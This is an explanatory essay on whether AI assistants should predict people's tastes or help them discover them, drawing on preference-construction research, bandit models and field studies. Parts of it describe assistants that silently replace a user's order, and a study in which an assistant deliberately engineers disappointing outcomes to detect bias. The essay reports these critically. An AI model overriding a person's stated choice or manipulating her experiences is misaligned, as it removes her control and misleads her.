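# Should AI assistants predict what people will like, or let them find out?

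## What it means to discover a preference, and what an assistant can take over

Preference discovery is learning what one likes or values by experiencing options, such as eating a dish, hearing an album or doing a job. An AI assistant can replace part of this process by predicting what a person will enjoy, so that she doesn't have to try every option. Whether this shortcut is worth taking depends on how accurate the prediction is and on what else she would have gained from trying the options.

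A twenty-two-year-old woman has just moved to a new city. She needs dinner tonight, and the restaurants on her street serve a cuisine she has never eaten. A colleague keeps playing a kind of music she can't yet make sense of, and she wants to know whether it is for her. She also has to choose a first career, and has a place on a teacher-training course and an offer from a town-planning office. She doesn't know what she would like in any of these cases, and finding out would take very different amounts of time. She will know about the dinner within the hour. The music may take a dozen hearings, and her taste may change as she listens. Each career takes years to try, and she will have time for a handful at most.

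Cases like the music are a reason to use the word "discovery" carefully. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) separate three ways doing a thing can change how much a person wants to do it. The listener may discover a liking she didn't know she had, acquire a new taste, or form a habit, which can keep her listening without any change in her preferences.

### Uncovered or built

On one account, a person already has a preference about a dish before she tastes it, and eating it reveals that preference to her. The economist Charles Plott named this idea the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). As Sugden (2024) summarizes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, every person has coherent preferences, but her decisions do not necessarily reveal them. Biases can sway her in an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive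 and experience she comes to make considered choices that reflect her stable underlying preferences. As an example, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) report in *Preference Discovery* that one of them had never eaten celeriac and expected to dislike it, but liked it when she finally tried it.

The rival account is that people often construct a preference while choosing, or while answering a question about what they want, rather than uncovering one they already had. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reached this conclusion after reviewing more than two decades of experiments. The main evidence is an inconsistency that psychologists call preference reversal. In a Las Vegas casino, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12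 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose, they split about evenly. They then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put the higher price on the long shot.

If a person had a ranking of the two bets stored in her head, she should give the same ranking whether she chooses between them or prices them. Instead, people often chose one bet and put a higher price on the other. Economists did not welcome this result. Plott himself, with David Grether, ran experiments meant to discredit it. They worked through thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, but the reversals persisted.

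Later evidence was more mixed. According to Slovic, two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, which is roughly what Plott's hypothesis predicts. But Sugden and his collaborators tested the hypothesis around the turn of the century and found that violations of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, often persisted after repeated, paid experience of the same tasks. The successes are also hard to interpret, because someone who loses money every time she contradicts herself will learn to stop, whether or not she had a preference to begin with.

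Sugden reports a different objection from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Plott's approach explains sensible choices by true preferences and uses psychology only to explain the odd ones. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog, which is evidence that they use blur to judge distance even when they judge it well. Similarly, a preference that survives practice needs explaining as much as one that doesn't.

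The casino bets are a limited guide to how people learn what food they like, though. A bet is hard to evaluate because the player must weigh a chance against a sum of money, and playing it reveals no hidden taste. Simonson similarly argues in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* that much of the evidence for constructed preferences reflects people's difficulty in evaluating absolute values and trade-offs, which leads them to rely on whatever comparison is available. He thinks people also have inherent preferences, which matter most when they actually experience the thing. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, counters that theories of construction never ruled out stable preferences, and that it is unclear what an "inherent" preference is.

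In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) take a middle position, which they attribute to most researchers, that people construct their preferences when they are new to a category and develop stable ones with experience. Their example is an expectant father shopping for a pushchair. He notices that some are heavy but can't tell whether the weight makes them steady or awkward to steer. A mother who has already owned a heavy one is sure she wants a light one.

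Hoeffler and Ariely studied how preferences settle by having 84 students listen to unpleasant noises, chosen because nobody already has preferences among them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the points a listener earned. Preferences settled fastest among the students who had faced real trade-offs between noises. That fits the middle position, but a settled choice is weak evidence that a person has found her favourite. Delaney and colleagues point out that a person who stops trying new things stops learning, so her choices look stable even if she has missed something she would like more.

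So the two accounts probably apply to different choices the young woman makes. Whether she likes tamarind is already close to a fact about her, much more so than what she wants from working life. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that consumers have a limited capacity to process information, often lack well-defined preferences, and build them with strategies that vary with the task. Slovic includes jobs and careers among the choices in which people do not simply read their preferences off a master list.

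An assistant can, in principle, infer a person's existing preference from her past orders or her answers to well-chosen questions. It can't do this if the preference doesn't exist yet. She will answer the questions anyway, but she will be making up her answers on the spot, and different wording might change them. The assistant might still predict, from the histories of people who resemble her, that she would love teaching after two years in a classroom, just as anyone can predict that a newborn in Lisbon will grow up speaking Portuguese.

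Suppose teaching would lead her to value company, and working in the planning office would lead her to value quiet. Then "she will love teaching" and "she will love planning" can both be true, each on the condition that she takes that job, so the accuracy of the forecasts gives no reason to recommend one job over the other.

Recent AI work sometimes mixes the two accounts. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that AI agents should help users construct preferences. Its example is a novice buying hiking boots who can't answer a question about lug depth (how deep the tread is) because she has never heard of it. Yet the paper's formal model fits Plott's account of discovery, because each simulated user has a fixed target item from the start and becomes aware, step by step, of which of its features she cares about.

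### Exploring, exploiting and regret

Whichever account is right, she has to decide how much to try. Exploration means trying an uncertain option to learn about it, and exploitation means taking the option that looks best so far. The two compete because if she tries an unknown dish one evening, she gives up the chance to have the one she already knows she likes.

The usual model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A player faces several arms, learns what each pays only by pulling it, and wants to collect as much as she can over many pulls. In this model, "regret" means the total payoff she lost by not pulling the best arm every time.

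Suppose she will eat out ten times and scores each dinner from 0 to 10. She knows the noodle soup is a 7. Two dishes she has never tried would turn out to be a 4 and a 9. If she has the soup every night, she collects 70 points. The best dish every night would have given her 90, so her regret is 20. If she tries the 4 on the first night and the 9 on the second, then stays with the 9, she collects 85 and her regret is 5. If an assistant correctly told her to order the 9 from the first night on, her regret would be zero.

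The bandit model fits the choice of a career less well. It works best when someone can try the options many times, and she can try only a few careers. Its simplest form also assumes that an option is equally rewarding however often she chooses it. But according to the construction account, spending years in a job changes what the job is worth to her.

### Four kinds of help

An assistant can take part in this process in four ways. The table orders them by how much of her own search they replace, from most to least.

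| Kind of help | Dinner | First career | What she still does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing for her | It orders a dish, which arrives at her door | It accepts the teaching place and declines the planning job | Lives with the result |
| Proposing a short list | It picks three dishes out of sixty | It picks five occupations out of several hundred | Compares the five and decides |
| Exploring on her behalf | It reads menus and reviews, and asks the kitchen how hot the curry is | It asks people who left each job about the hours, the pay and their reasons | Weighs the findings against her own wishes |
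| Arranging trials that she judges | It orders small plates of four very different dishes | It sets up a week in a school and a week in the planning office | Tastes, works and judges |

If the assistant orders for her, dinner becomes a delegated choice, one that a person hands to another person or a machine, but she still has to eat it. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes purchases, which people can delegate because their value lies in the outcome, from consuming content such as music or video, an experience that "cannot be meaningfully delegated". So even with full delegation, she learns whether she likes the one dish that came, but nothing about the other fifty-nine. The career involves both a transaction, when she accepts an offer, and the experience of the years that follow.

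When the assistant gives her a short list, she makes only the final comparison. The assistant has already ruled out fifty-seven dishes by predicting what she would like, and she will probably never find out whether one of them would have been a favourite. If the list has only one dish, the assistant has made the whole choice for her.

An assistant that explores on her behalf takes over less, because it brings back facts about the options and leaves her to judge how they suit her. It can find out how many evenings a week teachers spend marking, but it can only predict how she will feel in a room of thirteen-year-olds. If it drops options because of that prediction, it is back to making a short list.

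When the assistant arranges trials, it takes over the planning, but she still has the experience and decides what she likes. Good planning can help a lot. HKUST (2015), a university in Hong Kong, describes experiments in which people sampled juices and perfumes. In the perfume test, participants smelled scents from either one category or three, and did so either once or four times. Breadth of experience was a better predictor than repetition of how well people learned their own preferences, which is a reason to order four different kinds of dishes rather than four curries.

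Whoever plans the trials influences what people conclude they like. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026) point out in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* that firms, platforms and policymakers often design the sequence and mix of experiences from which consumers learn their tastes, such as by bundling goods together. A week in the city's happiest school followed by the dullest week in the planning office would count as a trial of both careers, but it would be biased towards teaching.

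Commercial assistants already choose and propose products. Saracay and colleagues describe how ChatGPT Shopping Research, Perplexity Shopping and Amazon's Rufus ask a shopper in a chat what she wants, search for matching products and write recommendations for her to pick from. General agents such as ChatGPT's agent mode, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw do more. Sun describes users handing over whole tasks, such as an online purchase from browsing to payment. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) survey recommender systems built on such agents. They grade the systems by autonomy, from passive ranking to teams of cooperating agents, and note that many still end by giving the user a ranked list or a short list, however elaborate the earlier steps.

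These systems may serve a user badly when she doesn't yet know what she wants. On CoShop, a benchmark that simulates such shoppers, none of five models of the GPT-5.2 generation got the shopper to the right item more than 56% of the time. When the prediction is correct, no strategy has lower regret, since she gets the best dish from the first night. But regret measures only payoffs. If she had tried the dishes herself, she would also know what the 4 tasted like and why she prefers the 9, and she could order unaided in the next town. If she had tried both careers, she might have come to want something that no forecast had considered. These differences may be trivial for some choices and most of the point for others, so the question remains of when a correct prediction is as good as finding out.

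## What trying things costs, and why people try too little

A correct prediction saves a person from having to try things, so its value depends on what they would lose and gain by trying them. Suppose a visit to the young woman's usual café is worth 6 points to her, and a new café opens across the road. She thinks there is a 30% chance that a visit there would be worth 8 points and a 70% chance that it would be worth 4. Its expected value is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.2 points, so she would give up an average of 0.8 points by going there once instead of to her usual café.

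But if the new café is an 8, she can keep going there and gain 2 points on every later visit. If it is a 4, she goes back to the old one and loses nothing more. So the trial adds an expected 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points to each later visit. Including the trial itself, she loses 0.2 points on average if she makes one later visit, gains 0.4 if she makes two, and gains 29.2 if she makes fifty.

In general, the value of a trial is n × G − C, where n is the number of later uses, G is the expected improvement per use (counting cases where she goes back to her old choice as zero), and C is what she expects to give up on the day of the trial. A trial is worth more when she will use what she learns more often, which is a reason to try the cafés in her first month in the city rather than her last.

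A trial is also worth more when the outcome is less certain. Suppose the new café had a 15% chance of being a 12 and was otherwise a 4. Its average would still be 5.2, but each later visit would gain 0.9 points on average, and one later visit would be enough to make the trial worthwhile. If she knew the café was worth exactly 5.2, it would never be worth trying.

But the original café will probably disappoint her. With fifty later visits, she has a 70% chance of losing 2 points and a 30% chance of gaining 102. If she judges new cafés by how they usually turn out, she will conclude that trying them is a mistake.

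The example also assumes that she can learn what a café is worth to her from one visit. If she has to hear a kind of music a dozen times to know whether she likes it, she incurs C twelve times. Trying a career uses up some of the years in which she could have benefited from what she learned.

People respond to how many more chances they will have to use what they learn, at least in simple games. *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* describes an apple-picking task in which players sometimes had six picks in a row and sometimes fewer. When they had six, they started with less familiar options, even though those had a lower expected value.

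### How a person gets stuck

Regret in the bandit model has a short formula. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, give one that comes to this:

R = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) × Tₖ

Here μ* is the average payoff of the best option, μₖ is the average payoff of option k, and Tₖ is the number of times she has chosen option k. For each option, she multiplies how far its average payoff falls short of the best by how often she chose it, and adds up the results.

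If the new café is an 8 and she never tries it, her regret over 51 visits (the possible trial and the fifty afterwards) is 2 × 51 = 102. If it is a 4 and she tries it once, her regret is 2. Before she knows which it is, never trying has an expected regret of 30.6 and trying once has an expected regret of 1.4. The difference, 29.2, is again the value of the trial.

A person who always takes the option that looks best so far will never try the new café, because 5.2 is less than 6. She can get stuck even if she does try it. Suppose it really averages 8, but she goes on a night when the cook is ill and has a dinner worth 4. She won't go back, so she will never find out she was wrong. If she had a lucky first dinner at a bad café instead, she would go back and soon notice her mistake. So the mistakes she never corrects tend to be underestimates.

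Liquin and Gopnik, in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, tested children and adults on a task with this kind of trap, where a player who avoids losses may stop learning. The children explored more and learned more. An assistant can make the trap worse. Chan and colleagues prove that if an assistant simply repeats the most frequent choice of someone who always picks whichever option has worked best so far, both can permanently settle on the wrong option.

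Cohen and Teodorescu (2021) argue in *On the Effect of Practice on Exploration and Exploitation* that people can try too few strategies as well as too few options, and that this can show up as too much switching between options. For instance, someone who eats somewhere different every night may never have tried settling on a favourite.

### The Underground strike

The best evidence from outside the laboratory that people try too little comes from a strike on the London Underground. On 5 and 6 February 2014, it closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of the time. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular morning commuters before, during and after the strike. If these commuters had already found their best routes, those who had to take another route during the strike should have gone back to their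 old one once the stations reopened.

Most commuters went back to their usual route after the strike, but some didn't. The study looked at people who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike. On 14 February, a week after normal service resumed, the share making a different journey was 1.2 to 5.4 percentage points higher among those the strike had affected than among the rest. The estimate depends on who is counted as affected. The study's preferred figure, 5.4, counts everyone who left their usual route on the strike days, which may include people who would have changed route anyway. Counting only people whose usual station closed gives 2.6, but this leaves out anyone who lost a connecting station.

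One commuter had always travelled from Sydenham to Canary Wharf, but started from Elverson Road during the strike, then alternated between the two routes for a while before settling on the new one. That looks more like comparing two options than falling into a new habit.

The affected commuters, including those who didn't switch routes, saved an average of about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey. They make the journey twice a day for years, and Larcom and colleagues valued the saving at about £380 over four years. In the standard theory of search, a person should stop trying new options only when the next trial costs more than she expects to gain from it. So high search costs could explain the missed routes only if trying a new route for one day cost a commuter more than £380, which Larcom and colleagues find implausible.

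The £380 is a rough estimate. It assumes the gain lasts four years, but the records end about a week after the strike. It also assumes a high value for time, since 40 seconds a day adds up to only about eleven hours over four years. At £10 an hour, the saving would still be worth about £110, a lot to give up to avoid taking a different train once. The 2017 journal version of *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* is a little more careful and says in its abstract that search costs "alone" are an unlikely explanation.

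Much of what these commuters learned was facts about their routes rather than their own tastes. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, and there were signs that people on slow lines were more likely to switch. A journey planner could have told them some of this, although, according to the paper, many of them had probably used one already. Other discoveries were closer to taste. One man told the BBC that he had taken a river bus to work because of the strike, had enjoyed it, and thought he would take it home too.

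### Long runs in the supermarket

In laboratory games with money rewards, people become more likely to try something else the longer they have stuck with one option. This makes sense if the options change over time, because what a player knows about the others goes out of date. But Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues found that, among more than 280,000 British supermarket shoppers, the longer a shopper had been buying one product, the less likely they were to switch.

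According to Bainbridge's *When people are willing to try new products*, the researchers used several years of loyalty-card records for beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt, and kept only people with at least 50 purchases in a category. About 10% of people showed the opposite pattern. The team also sent coupons to thousands of shoppers. *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017) reports that those who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use a coupon for a new product.

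At least part of this pattern has a less worrying explanation than people getting stuck in habits. A shopper who dislikes a yogurt soon drops it, so most long runs are of yogurts she likes. Her chance of switching would fall as a run went on even if she were learning her tastes well. The researchers also left price out of their model, and a shopper might stay with one brand because it is cheap.

Love's own explanation is that people come to prefer what they have been buying, and that their first choice is fairly arbitrary. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* develops this idea and reports an experiment in which people's preferences moved towards the features of what they had chosen and away from the features of what they had rejected. If this happens with yogurt, the shopper is partly constructing her preference through her choices. She may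 be missing a yogurt she could have come to like just as much, which is a much smaller loss than missing her one true favourite.

### Letting a coin decide

Routes and yogurts are low-stakes choices that people repeat many times. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, studied larger decisions through a website where people struggling to decide could flip a virtual coin. He collected 22,511 usable tosses over about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job, and surveyed people two and six months later. Heads usually meant making a change, and tails meant leaving things as they were.

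Because the coin was random, the heads and tails groups should have been alike at the start. On important decisions, such as leaving a job or a partner, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to report making the change. Levitt estimates that, for people swayed by the coin, changing raised happiness six months later by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. The estimated effect after two months was much smaller and could have been chance. He suggests that people may be too cautious about big changes, because those who are torn should on average be equally happy either way if they are judging their options correctly. For minor decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, he found no clear effect on happiness.

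The 2.2-point estimate needs to be interpreted with some care. The heads and tails groups differed in average happiness by only about a quarter of a point. Levitt divides this gap by 0.11 because the coin changed the behaviour of only about one person in nine, but the division also makes any bias in the gap about nine times bigger. The same method gives a gain of 5.2 points out of ten for quitting a job, with a very wide margin of error, and it's hard to believe that leaving a job typically raises happiness that much.

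Several things could have biased the results. The participants volunteered, and were mostly young, male, highly educated followers of Levitt's popular work who liked the idea of settling a dilemma with a coin. They reported their own actions and happiness, and might have wanted to justify what they had done. Many never answered the later surveys. In an earlier version of the study, Levitt (2016) used reports from participants' friends to compare reply rates after two months. About 86% of those who had followed the coin replied, against 80% of those who hadn't. He thinks these problems probably exaggerate how many people obeyed the coin, but sees less reason to expect a strong bias in the effect on happiness.

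Even if the estimate is right, it applies to people who were undecided enough for a coin to sway them, so it gives someone who is happy in her job no reason to leave. The estimate also measures the effect of making a change, not of trying something out. The woman in the café example can go back to her usual place the next day, but someone who leaves a partner or resigns from a job often can't go back.

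### Who can afford to try

In the café example, one number stands for everything that a trial takes. In practice, this includes money, time that she could have spent on something she already enjoys, and mental effort. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people seek out uncertain options up to a point but avoid them when overall uncertainty is very high, and attributes this avoidance to the effort of dealing with uncertainty. A newcomer to a city, who has the most to gain from trying things, may therefore go back to whatever she already knows.

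*The effect of switching costs on choice-inertia and its consequences* describes an experiment in which higher costs for switching between options made more people stay with a single option throughout. In many cases it was the worse option, and they had explored too little to discover that.

Bad experiences are harder to offset with later good ones. A dull dinner wastes an evening, but a dish that she turns out to be allergic to could put her in hospital. If a failed trial could use up her savings, she can't count on having later chances to benefit from what she learned. Trying one thing can also rule out another. If she spends two years in the planning office, the place on the teacher-training course will probably have gone to someone else.

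The same trial can therefore be sensible for one person and reckless for another. Suppose a second woman can afford only one dinner out a month, so a bad one spoils her only treat and is worth 1 to her instead of 4. She can now expect to lose 2.9 points on the trial. She still gains 0.6 on each later visit, so she needs five of them, over five months, to come out ahead. Someone who eats out weekly and rates a bad dinner a 4 comes out ahead in two weeks. People with less money often lose more when a trial fails, and also tend to have fewer later occasions to make up the loss.

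Levitt's data offer only weak evidence on this. Across all decisions, making a change raised happiness six months later by an estimated 0.73 points for people with higher incomes and 0.24 points for those with lower incomes, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be due to chance.

The gains and losses from trying something new can fall on different people, as they did in the strike. Larcom and colleagues estimate that about 5% of the affected commuters found a better route. The other 95% got only the delays, which averaged four and a half minutes a journey. Larcom and colleagues calculate that the time saved in later years outweighs all the time lost. A few minutes' delay was a nuisance for an office worker with flexible hours, but a cleaner who loses pay for arriving late has a good reason not to try a new route on a working morning, even if there is probably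 a faster one.

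## How an assistant can explore on a person's behalf

Someone who always orders her usual dish will never find out that she would have preferred another one. An assistant could help by ordering something different for her now and then. But it can't taste the food, so it has to work out how much she liked each dish from what she asks for next.

Chan and colleagues study this problem with the assistive multi-armed bandit, a version of the bandit model with two players. Suppose the young woman gets her dinner through an assistant every night. Each night has three steps:

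1. She asks for a dish, going by the dinners she has had so far.
2. The assistant sees her request and orders either that dish or a different one.
3. She eats what arrives and learns how good it is. The assistant knows which dish arrived, but not how much she enjoyed it.

Let hₜ be her request on night t, aₜ the dish that arrives, and rₜ her enjoyment of it. When she makes her request, she knows every earlier dish and how much she enjoyed it. When the assistant orders, it has access to every earlier dish and all her requests, including tonight's, but not to her enjoyment on any night. The goal for both is to keep her regret low.

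### Repeating her most common request

The assistant's task is easy if she already knows what she likes and only sometimes asks for the wrong thing. It can order whatever she has requested most often. Suppose there are two dishes, the better one is worth 2 points more to her, and she asks for it 64% of the time. On her own, she would lose an average of 0.72 points a night for as long as she kept ordering. With the assistant, her expected regret over all future nights is at most

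(μ* − μ₂) / (√f* − √f₂)² = 2 / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 50 points,

where f* and f₂ are the shares of her requests that go to the better and the worse dish. If there are more dishes, each worse one adds a term like this. Someone who still has to learn what she likes can't count on a fixed limit like this. Even with the best strategy, her regret can keep growing with the logarithm of the number of dinners.

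If she is still learning what she likes, though, the same assistant can make the effect of one bad dinner permanent. Suppose the curry is better than the soup on average, but her first curry is bad, so she goes back to asking for soup. Soup soon becomes her most common request, and the assistant can then send it every night from then on. Chan and colleagues show that her regret can grow by a constant amount per night on average.

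The assistant can even stop someone from discovering a preference she would have found on her own. Suppose she asks for the curry one night in ten out of curiosity. Without an assistant, she would eventually learn that she likes it better than the soup. But an assistant that assumes she already knows what she likes will treat those requests as mistakes and send soup, so she never gets to try the curry.

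This problem can arise even when the system lets people choose for themselves. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar loop in which a recommender offers two items and the user picks one. If it has mostly offered her noodles, she has mostly learned about noodles, so she picks them when she is unsure, and the system offers more. She may even turn down the dish she would like best because she knows too little about it. The paper gives an algorithm that allows for her inexperience, but its guarantee weakens the more slowly she learns, and the system won't learn what she likes if she never learns it herself.

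### Ever rarer trials

One solution is for the assistant to order every dish from time to time, whatever she asks for. For example, it could take the dishes in turn on nights 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, and order her most common request on the other nights. By night 100 it will have made 10 of these trials, and by night 10,000 it will have made 100, or one night in a hundred. The trials never stop, so her average for each dish eventually becomes accurate, but they become so rare that the average enjoyment she loses to them per night shrinks towards zero.

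Chan and colleagues prove that a schedule of this kind works for anyone who asks for the dish with the best average so far more often than any other. Her average regret per night, R(T)/T, goes to zero as T grows, where R(T) is her total regret after T nights. She can ask for dishes at random the rest of the time, and she doesn't have to explore.

This guarantee only covers the very long run, though. With sixty dishes on the menu, the example schedule would take 3,600 nights, or almost ten years, to try each one once. The assistant could run more trials early on, but then she would also have more bad dinners during that time. It would also need to know about her allergies, since the proof requires it to order every dish again and again.

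### What a change of order reveals

So far, the assistant has only counted her requests. It can sometimes learn much more from them.

Suppose each dinner is either good or bad. After a good dinner, she asks for the same dish the next night, and after a bad one, she asks for a different dish at random. This rule, called "win-stay, lose-shift", works poorly on its own. If she has only two dishes, dumplings that are good 80% of the time and soup that is good 40% of the time, she switches after 20% of her dumpling dinners and 60% of her soup dinners, so in the long run she still eats soup a quarter of the time.

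But her rule tells the assistant exactly how last night's dinner went. If she asks for the dish that arrived last night, it was good. If she asks for anything else, it was bad. Here is how six nights might go with curry added to the menu:

| Night | She asks for | What the assistant learns | It orders | Her dinner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Soup | Nothing yet | Soup | Good |
| 2 | Soup | The soup was good | Soup | Bad |
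| 3 | Curry | The soup was bad | Dumplings | Good |
| 4 | Dumplings | The dumplings were good | Dumplings | Good |
| 5 | Dumplings | The dumplings were good | Dumplings | Bad |
| 6 | Soup | The dumplings were bad | Dumplings | Good |

On night 3, she asks for curry only because her rule happened to pick it, so the assistant loses nothing by trying the dumplings instead. On night 6, she would have given up on the dumplings because of one bad dinner. The assistant has counted two good dinners out of three for the dumplings and one out of two for the soup, so it orders the dumplings again. It will find out how they were when she makes her request on night 7.

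Since the assistant can reconstruct every payoff, it can use any strategy available to a single player who felt the payoffs, including the best one. A person who does badly alone can therefore perform optimally with help, and may end up doing better than a more skilled learner whose requests reveal less to the assistant.

The result depends on each dinner having only two possible outcomes. If she rated dinners from 0 to 10 and stayed with anything above a 5, she would make the same request after a 6 as after a 10. Chan and colleagues also prove a more general limit. For the assistant to choose the wrong dish with probability at most f, her requests must contain at least (1 − f) × log₂N − 1 bits of information about which of the N dishes is best. For sixty dishes and a 10% error rate, that is about 4.3 bits. Each signal to stay or shift carries at most one bit, so she would have to send at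 least five, and in practice many more.

The model assumes that she can't tell the assistant whether she liked her dinner, and an obvious objection is that she could. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) defends a similar assumption on the grounds that very few users of recommender systems give detailed feedback. That is plausible for short videos, but much less so for an assistant she already talks to, which could ask her one question after dinner. If she answered honestly, the assistant would face an ordinary bandit problem and wouldn't have to infer what she liked from her requests.

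### The simulations

Chan and colleagues tested assistance on simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, and its probability of giving 1 was drawn at random and then stayed fixed. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner and then paired it with other kinds. The table shows how many more or fewer rewards of 1 the person collected over the 50 rounds because of the assistant.

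| How the person learns | Assistant trained for this kind of learner | Assistant trained for someone who already knows what she likes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the best so far, but one time in ten at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
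| Uses a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The win-stay, lose-shift person gained the most from help. Her regret with help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best learner without help. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help because the assistant's training was imperfect. An ideal assistant would have ordered what that learner asked for.

An assistant that assumed a learner already knew her tastes left her worse off than no assistant would have in four of five cases. The person who mostly asked for the best option so far lost the most, probably because the assistant ignored the random requests through which she would have learned. In a separate test, Chan and colleagues had a program use five of a learner's requests to estimate the payoffs. When the program assumed she already knew what she liked, its estimates were worse than those made with no data for three of the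 five learning styles.

An assistant that recognizes a person is learning can still harm her if it is wrong about how she learns. An assistant trained for the third kind of learner in the table left the first kind 2.18 payoffs worse off. One trained for the near-optimal learner harmed five of the six kinds of people tested, including the one who already knew her tastes. It was safest to assume the first kind, since an assistant trained for that kind helped all four imperfect learners.

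No real people took part, so it is unclear which row, if any, describes the young woman. She might also use different rules for different kinds of choices.

### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version of the model, the assistant decides each night whether to order a dish itself or let her order. It learns about her tastes only on the nights when she orders. Chan and colleagues found that the trained assistant began by ordering all the options about equally often, so that she could form an opinion of each. Then it let her order and watched what she picked. For the remaining nights, it ordered the dish it estimated was her favourite. An assistant trained for someone who already knew her own tastes skipped the first stage.

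This is a sensible plan for a new cuisine. A week of different dishes and a few nights of free choice could show her what to order for the rest of the year. Della Lena and colleagues find that people learn their tastes most accurately by trying one good at a time, because they can't tell which part of a bundle they enjoyed. So the assistant should avoid mixed platters in that first week.

The plan puts most of the bad dinners first, though, and she might give up on the assistant before the plan starts to help. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) finds that more novelty starts to make things worse sooner for recommender users with short histories than for other users. A system also has the most to learn about these users.

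*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) works out when an early loss of this kind is worth taking. In its example, an assistant chooses which tests a doctor sees, and she badly overrates the most informative of the three available. If the assistant leaves that test out, her expected error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each one after that. If it includes all three, her expected error is 0.2525 for the first patient and then zero, assuming she learns what a test is worth by using it once. Including the test therefore gives a lower total error only if she sees at least three patients, and the choice depends on how much weight the assistant's designers give to later patients. The doctor is learning facts rather than her own tastes, but the trade-off is the same as with the café.

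An assistant that only watches a person's choices may learn little more than her favourite. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone learn but can't intervene. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, it can work out her best option but not how she feels about the others. Someone who orders dumplings every night might like the soup almost as much or hate it, so when the restaurant runs out of dumplings, the assistant won't know what to send. It could learn more if she sometimes ordered other dishes, and chose the ones she liked better more often.

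### Suggesting instead of overriding

The model's biggest practical problem is that the assistant replaces the customer's order without asking. A customer who asks for soup and gets dumplings will probably complain, and may start ordering for herself. The model counts only how much she enjoys the food, not her wish to choose it.

In Yao and colleagues' 2021 model, the system can't override her choices. It recommends an option, and she accepts or rejects it without revealing how much she enjoyed it. The system can still find her best option, but far more slowly than if it could see how much she enjoyed each one. Cutting its chance of error from 10% to 1% takes about ten times as many recommendations, rather than about twice as many. The model also assumes that she will accept any option that might still be the best, which people who are stuck in a habit often won't do.

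If she accepts everything, a different problem arises. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) considers users who have information the recommender lacks. When they follow its advice blindly, their choices reveal very little of that information, and improving the advice takes exponentially more users as the advice gets better. Telling users when the recommender has no clear recommendation largely solves this, because they then have to rely on their own judgement and their choices become informative again.

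An assistant can also narrow the options and leave the final choice to her. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires. People who chose from options narrowed by an AI agent did about 30% better than people playing alone, and slightly better than the agent alone. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the game had a fixed scoring rule, so it tested skill rather than whether people discovered what they liked.

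An assistant built on a language model may also be a poor explorer. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that language models choose rigidly between two options. It proposes testing whether their advice makes people choose rigidly too, which would be useful to know before anyone relies on these models to plan trials.

### Misjudged dinners and changing tastes

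All these results assume she judges her dinners accurately. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person with confirmation bias, who is more likely to count a bad dinner as good if she expected to like it. After a few good experiences with a mediocre dish, she can become so sure it is good that no bad dinner changes her mind. In one simulation, she had 17 times the regret of an unbiased person after 1,000 rounds. Ever rarer trials of other dishes might not correct this, because she could keep asking for the mediocre one however good the others were.

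An assistant may not be able to tell that she is biased. Suppose she has a simpler bias and notices only half of her good dinners. At a restaurant where 80% of dinners are good, she will behave exactly like an unbiased person at a restaurant where 40% are. Biechy and colleagues prove that an assistant cannot distinguish the two by watching her choices, however long it watches. This hardly matters for picking a dish, because she still ranks the dishes correctly. Confirmation bias is more harmful, and the assistant could detect it by repeatedly making her favourite dish disappoint her and checking whether she kept asking for it. In the simulations this took 16 to 27 rounds, which Biechy and colleagues consider far too disruptive for real use. They also say assistants should never fabricate outcomes.

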